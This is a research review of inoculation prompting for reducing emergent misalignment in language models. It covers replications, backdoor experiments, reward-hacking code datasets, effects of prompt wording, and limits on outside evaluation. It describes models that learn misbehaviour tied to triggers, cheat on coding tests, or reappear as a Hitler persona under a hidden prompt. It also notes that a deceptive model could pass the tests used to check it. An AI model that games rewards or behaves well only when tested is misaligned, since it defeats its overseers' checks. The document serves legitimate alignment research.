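Tan and colleagues tested "You are a malicious, evil assistant." on three datasets: insecure code, gamed grading rules and unpopular tastes. It greatly reduced emergent misalignment in all three. They also reproduced the effect in GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-32B. Other researchers have since tried the same prompt or similar ones:

| Who repeated it | What they used | Outcome |
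|---|---|---|
| Dubiński and colleagues | The same prompt and GPT-4.1, with new runs | Little misalignment in standard tests |
| The forum experiment on medical advice | The same prompt, with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Misalignment fell from 37.4% to 3.6% |
| *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* | Several prompts and three smaller models | The strongest prompt cut misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% |
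| Riché and Warncke | Insecure code and weaker models | A general prompt failed, a specific one worked |
| Golechha and colleagues | Other models | No measurable benefit |

The failure in the insecure-code rebuild is hard to interpret. Riché and Warncke's prompt described general misalignment, as the "malicious, evil" prompt does, but they used a different misalignment test and only one seed per result. When they rebuilt the experiment on gamed grading rules, both the general and the specific prompt worked. General prompts may have less effect on weaker models. Riché and other colleagues later found that the "malicious, evil" prompt often failed to make such models misbehave before training.

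*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends the setup to three open-weight models and four datasets, with task-specific prompts that follow those of Tan and colleagues. Keeping to the original prompts makes results easier to compare across models. But testing more models with these prompts can't show whether different wording would have worked as well.

The closest replication is of an experiment in which Dubiński and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on obviously wrong answers. Dymkiewicz and colleagues used the released set of 6,000 examples, the published training settings, and the same questions and grading prompts, changing only the training software. Under harmless test prompts, their inoculated model gave 3 misaligned answers out of 721, consistent with the low rate in the original. They wanted to test whether their stratified method would lower the rate further, but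 it was already close to zero. In a second comparison, the standard method gave 5 misaligned answers out of 742 and the stratified method gave 6 out of 731.

Published successes probably make inoculation look more reliable than it is. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* describes an attempt to inoculate against more realistic reward hacks than those in the original experiments. The writer wanted to include the results in an inoculation paper, but none of the prompts tried gave a clean reduction in misalignment. People who read only the published papers can't tell how many other prompts and datasets researchers tried and dropped.

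### A rebuild that went backwards

Riché and Warncke also rebuilt the experiment in which Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on persuasive but toxic Reddit replies, but couldn't reproduce even its starting point. All persuasiveness scores in the table are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Model before training | Training replies | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | About 0.08 | 0.58 | More persuasive |
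| Rebuild | About 0.32 | 0.17–0.18 | Less persuasive |

Riché and Warncke attribute the difference to subtle changes in the prompts, which could have made the base model worse at the task in the original experiment. This is plausible because a base model's answers can depend heavily on how a request is phrased. In the coding experiment, Wichers and colleagues' prompts got much better results than Riché and Warncke's, so neither group was consistently better at writing prompts.

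The prompts probably aren't the whole explanation, though. People wrote the training replies, so the replies' scores don't depend on how anyone prompted Qwen. Yet these scores were more than three times as high in the original as in the rebuild. Either the graders must have applied different standards or the two groups selected different replies.

This also explains why training had opposite effects, since fine-tuning moves a model towards its training data. The data scored higher than the untrained model in the original, so training made the model more persuasive, but it scored lower in the rebuild, so training made the model less persuasive. Before comparing the effects of inoculation, a group that rebuilds an experiment should check that the untrained model and the training data each score about the same as in the original.

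### When the original groups disagree

The two groups that introduced inoculation prompting also got conflicting results when only some of the training data was bad. In the backdoor experiment, where only half of the code was insecure, a prompt that simply called the model malicious worked poorly. In an online discussion of both papers, a member of Tan's group therefore predicted that inoculation would be much less effective on even slightly mixed data, unless the prompt fitted all of it.

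Wichers replied that inoculation had worked well in his group's experiment on an equal mix of honest and cheating code, even though a request to cheat came before every example. He suggested follow-up experiments because the results conflict.

The two experiments aren't directly comparable. In the backdoor data, a marker in the user's message showed which answers would be insecure, so the model could learn to misbehave only when it saw the marker. The mixed coding data had no such marker. Later evidence somewhat favors Wichers, at least for data without a backdoor. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues paired half of their inoculation prompts with clean answers, the unwanted trait spread no more than it had before.

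### Which claims survive another wording?

Some of the original experiments partly tested rewording by trying several prompts, but these prompts often differ too much to count as paraphrases. If a claim holds across all of them, it is probably fairly robust, but if it fails for some, the cause may be a change in the meaning rather than the wording.

| Claim | Training prompts tried | Does it hold? |
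|---|---|---|
| Asking for cheating code in training works better than asking for general solutions at test time | Four | Yes, for all four |
| A model trained this way writes better code than before training, even if every example cheats | Four | Only for two |
| Asking for insults in training works better than a safety instruction at test time | Five | For four |
| Telling a model to treat the user as right makes it less sycophantic | Nine | For most, but not for "respond" or "say" |
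| A short prompt about bad character nearly eliminates emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1 | Four | Only for the two that mention malice |
| To block a backdoor, the prompt must describe when the bad behaviour occurs | Five | Yes |
| Asking for an honest character in training makes honesty spread further | One | Untested |
| Stratified inoculation keeps unwanted traits from spreading | One per dataset | Untested |
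| Persona-preserving regularization stops reward hacking in reinforcement learning | One | Untested |

The backdoor result is more robust than a single prompt would suggest. Three prompts worked. One named the marker, another mentioned only "an unusual token", and the third described the behaviour as unusual without calling the model malicious. The two prompts that left out the condition were much less effective.

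The finding that inoculation helps has held up better across changes of wording than estimates of how much it helps. The Hitler experiment by Dubiński and colleagues is another example. After ordinary training, 11% of the models' answers were misaligned. Inoculation lowered this to 6% with the prompt about adopting an unexpected character and to 2% with the prompt about a well-known person of the 20th century. Researchers who each tried only one of these prompts would have reached very different estimates of how well inoculation works.

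Side effects are even less predictable. Wichers and colleagues found that two of the six inoculated models they tested were more willing to misbehave when asked to. After training on cheating code, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B cheated more on request and complied with more harmful instructions, but the base version of Qwen2-7B did not. They also found that using inoculation prompts with clean data had no effect on how well the model followed instructions after training on code, but made it worse at following them after training on Reddit replies. A developer would need to repeat these checks for each new model and dataset, even with the same kind of prompt.

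### What developers disclose

Outsiders who test a commercial model usually don't have the text that surrounded its training examples. Anthropic's summary of the work by Wichers and colleagues links to the code, but it describes inoculation as research by Anthropic fellows and doesn't discuss production models.

Anthropic has described other changes to the context in its production safety training. When it trained Claude 4, nearly all of its reinforcement learning tasks for harmlessness were chats without tools. It later added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts, while leaving the users' requests unchanged. The tools were of no use for those requests, but these changes substantially reduced harmful behaviour when the model worked as an agent.

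This is valuable evidence that training-time context matters in a commercial model as well as in small experiments, but it doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the tools and the system prompts changed together. "More varied" could mean new phrasings of the same instructions or new instructions, so an outsider couldn't repeat the training from that description.

OpenAI disclosed part of a training prompt when it explained ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, but only after the habit had spread. In *Claude's constitution*, a public document that guides the training of its models, Anthropic promises to be open about where Claude's behaviour departs from the company's intentions, including in system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. Such reports can describe how a model behaves without disclosing the prompts used to train it.

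Without the training prompts, an evaluator can still test a model under many system prompts, topics and answer formats. Any misbehavior this reveals is important, but a clean result is harder to interpret because the tests may have missed the prompt that triggers it. For example, Dubiński and colleagues trained models with the prompt about a well-known person. Those models called themselves Hitler 90% of the time when that prompt was restored, but never without a system prompt. To see this behavior, an evaluator who didn't know the prompt would have had to guess something very close to it.

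Knowing the training context's wording would make the search much easier. An evaluator who also had access to the model's internals could then rank test prompts by how close their hidden states are to those from the training context, the measure used in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*.

A developer may have a good reason not to publish an inoculation prompt, since anyone could use it to try to bring the bad behaviour back. As a compromise, the developer could give the prompt to evaluators in confidence. They could test the model under the original prompt and several paraphrases, then publish the results without the prompts. For comparison, they would also need a version of the model from before it was trained with the inoculation prompt.

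None of this would show whether a different training prompt would have worked better. To find that out, an evaluator would need the developer's records of the prompts it tried and rejected, or enough computing power to retrain the model.

### Is sensitivity to wording a fatal flaw?

If changing "behave" to "respond" can ruin a technique, a developer can't tell just by reading the prompt whether the technique will work. Critics could reasonably conclude that inoculation is too fragile to rely on, especially for serious risks.

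The obvious reply is that training already depends on many sensitive settings. A bad learning rate can also ruin a training run, so developers try several and keep the one that works best. They can compare prompts the same way in small training runs. Experiments by Wichers and colleagues support this reply, since most of their inoculation prompts worked better than the test-time alternative and the main problem was finding the best ones.

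But a prompt that works in a short run may not work in a long one. In preliminary tests with the coding and Reddit data, Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation could become less effective as training went on. They suspect that training gradually overrides the model's original understanding of the prompt. If so, developers need to test prompts in runs as long as the real one, which makes tuning the prompt much more expensive. They suggest mixing in general instruction-following data to preserve that understanding.

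Tuning also requires a developer to know what to look for. A general instruction that covered every kind of bad behaviour would be much easier to use. In the online discussion, a participant proposed telling the model to "Obtain reward by any means possible", including by malicious strategies. One of the researchers replied that such general instructions had worked less well than specific ones, perhaps because current models don't know enough about their training to work out what would earn a reward. The general "malicious, evil" prompt worked for Tan and colleagues on insecure code, but not on the backdoor data, where a developer would have needed to know that the behaviour was conditional.

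The comparison with learning rates is also weaker when bad behaviour is hard to detect. A bad learning rate usually shows up in ordinary test scores, but a badly worded inoculation prompt can produce a model that passes the standard tests and misbehaves under a system prompt nobody tried. Developers can tune a prompt to stop a model from cheating on coding tests, because they can run the code and count how often it cheats. They can't yet tune one as confidently against deception, because a deceptive model might also behave well in the tests they use to choose the wording.
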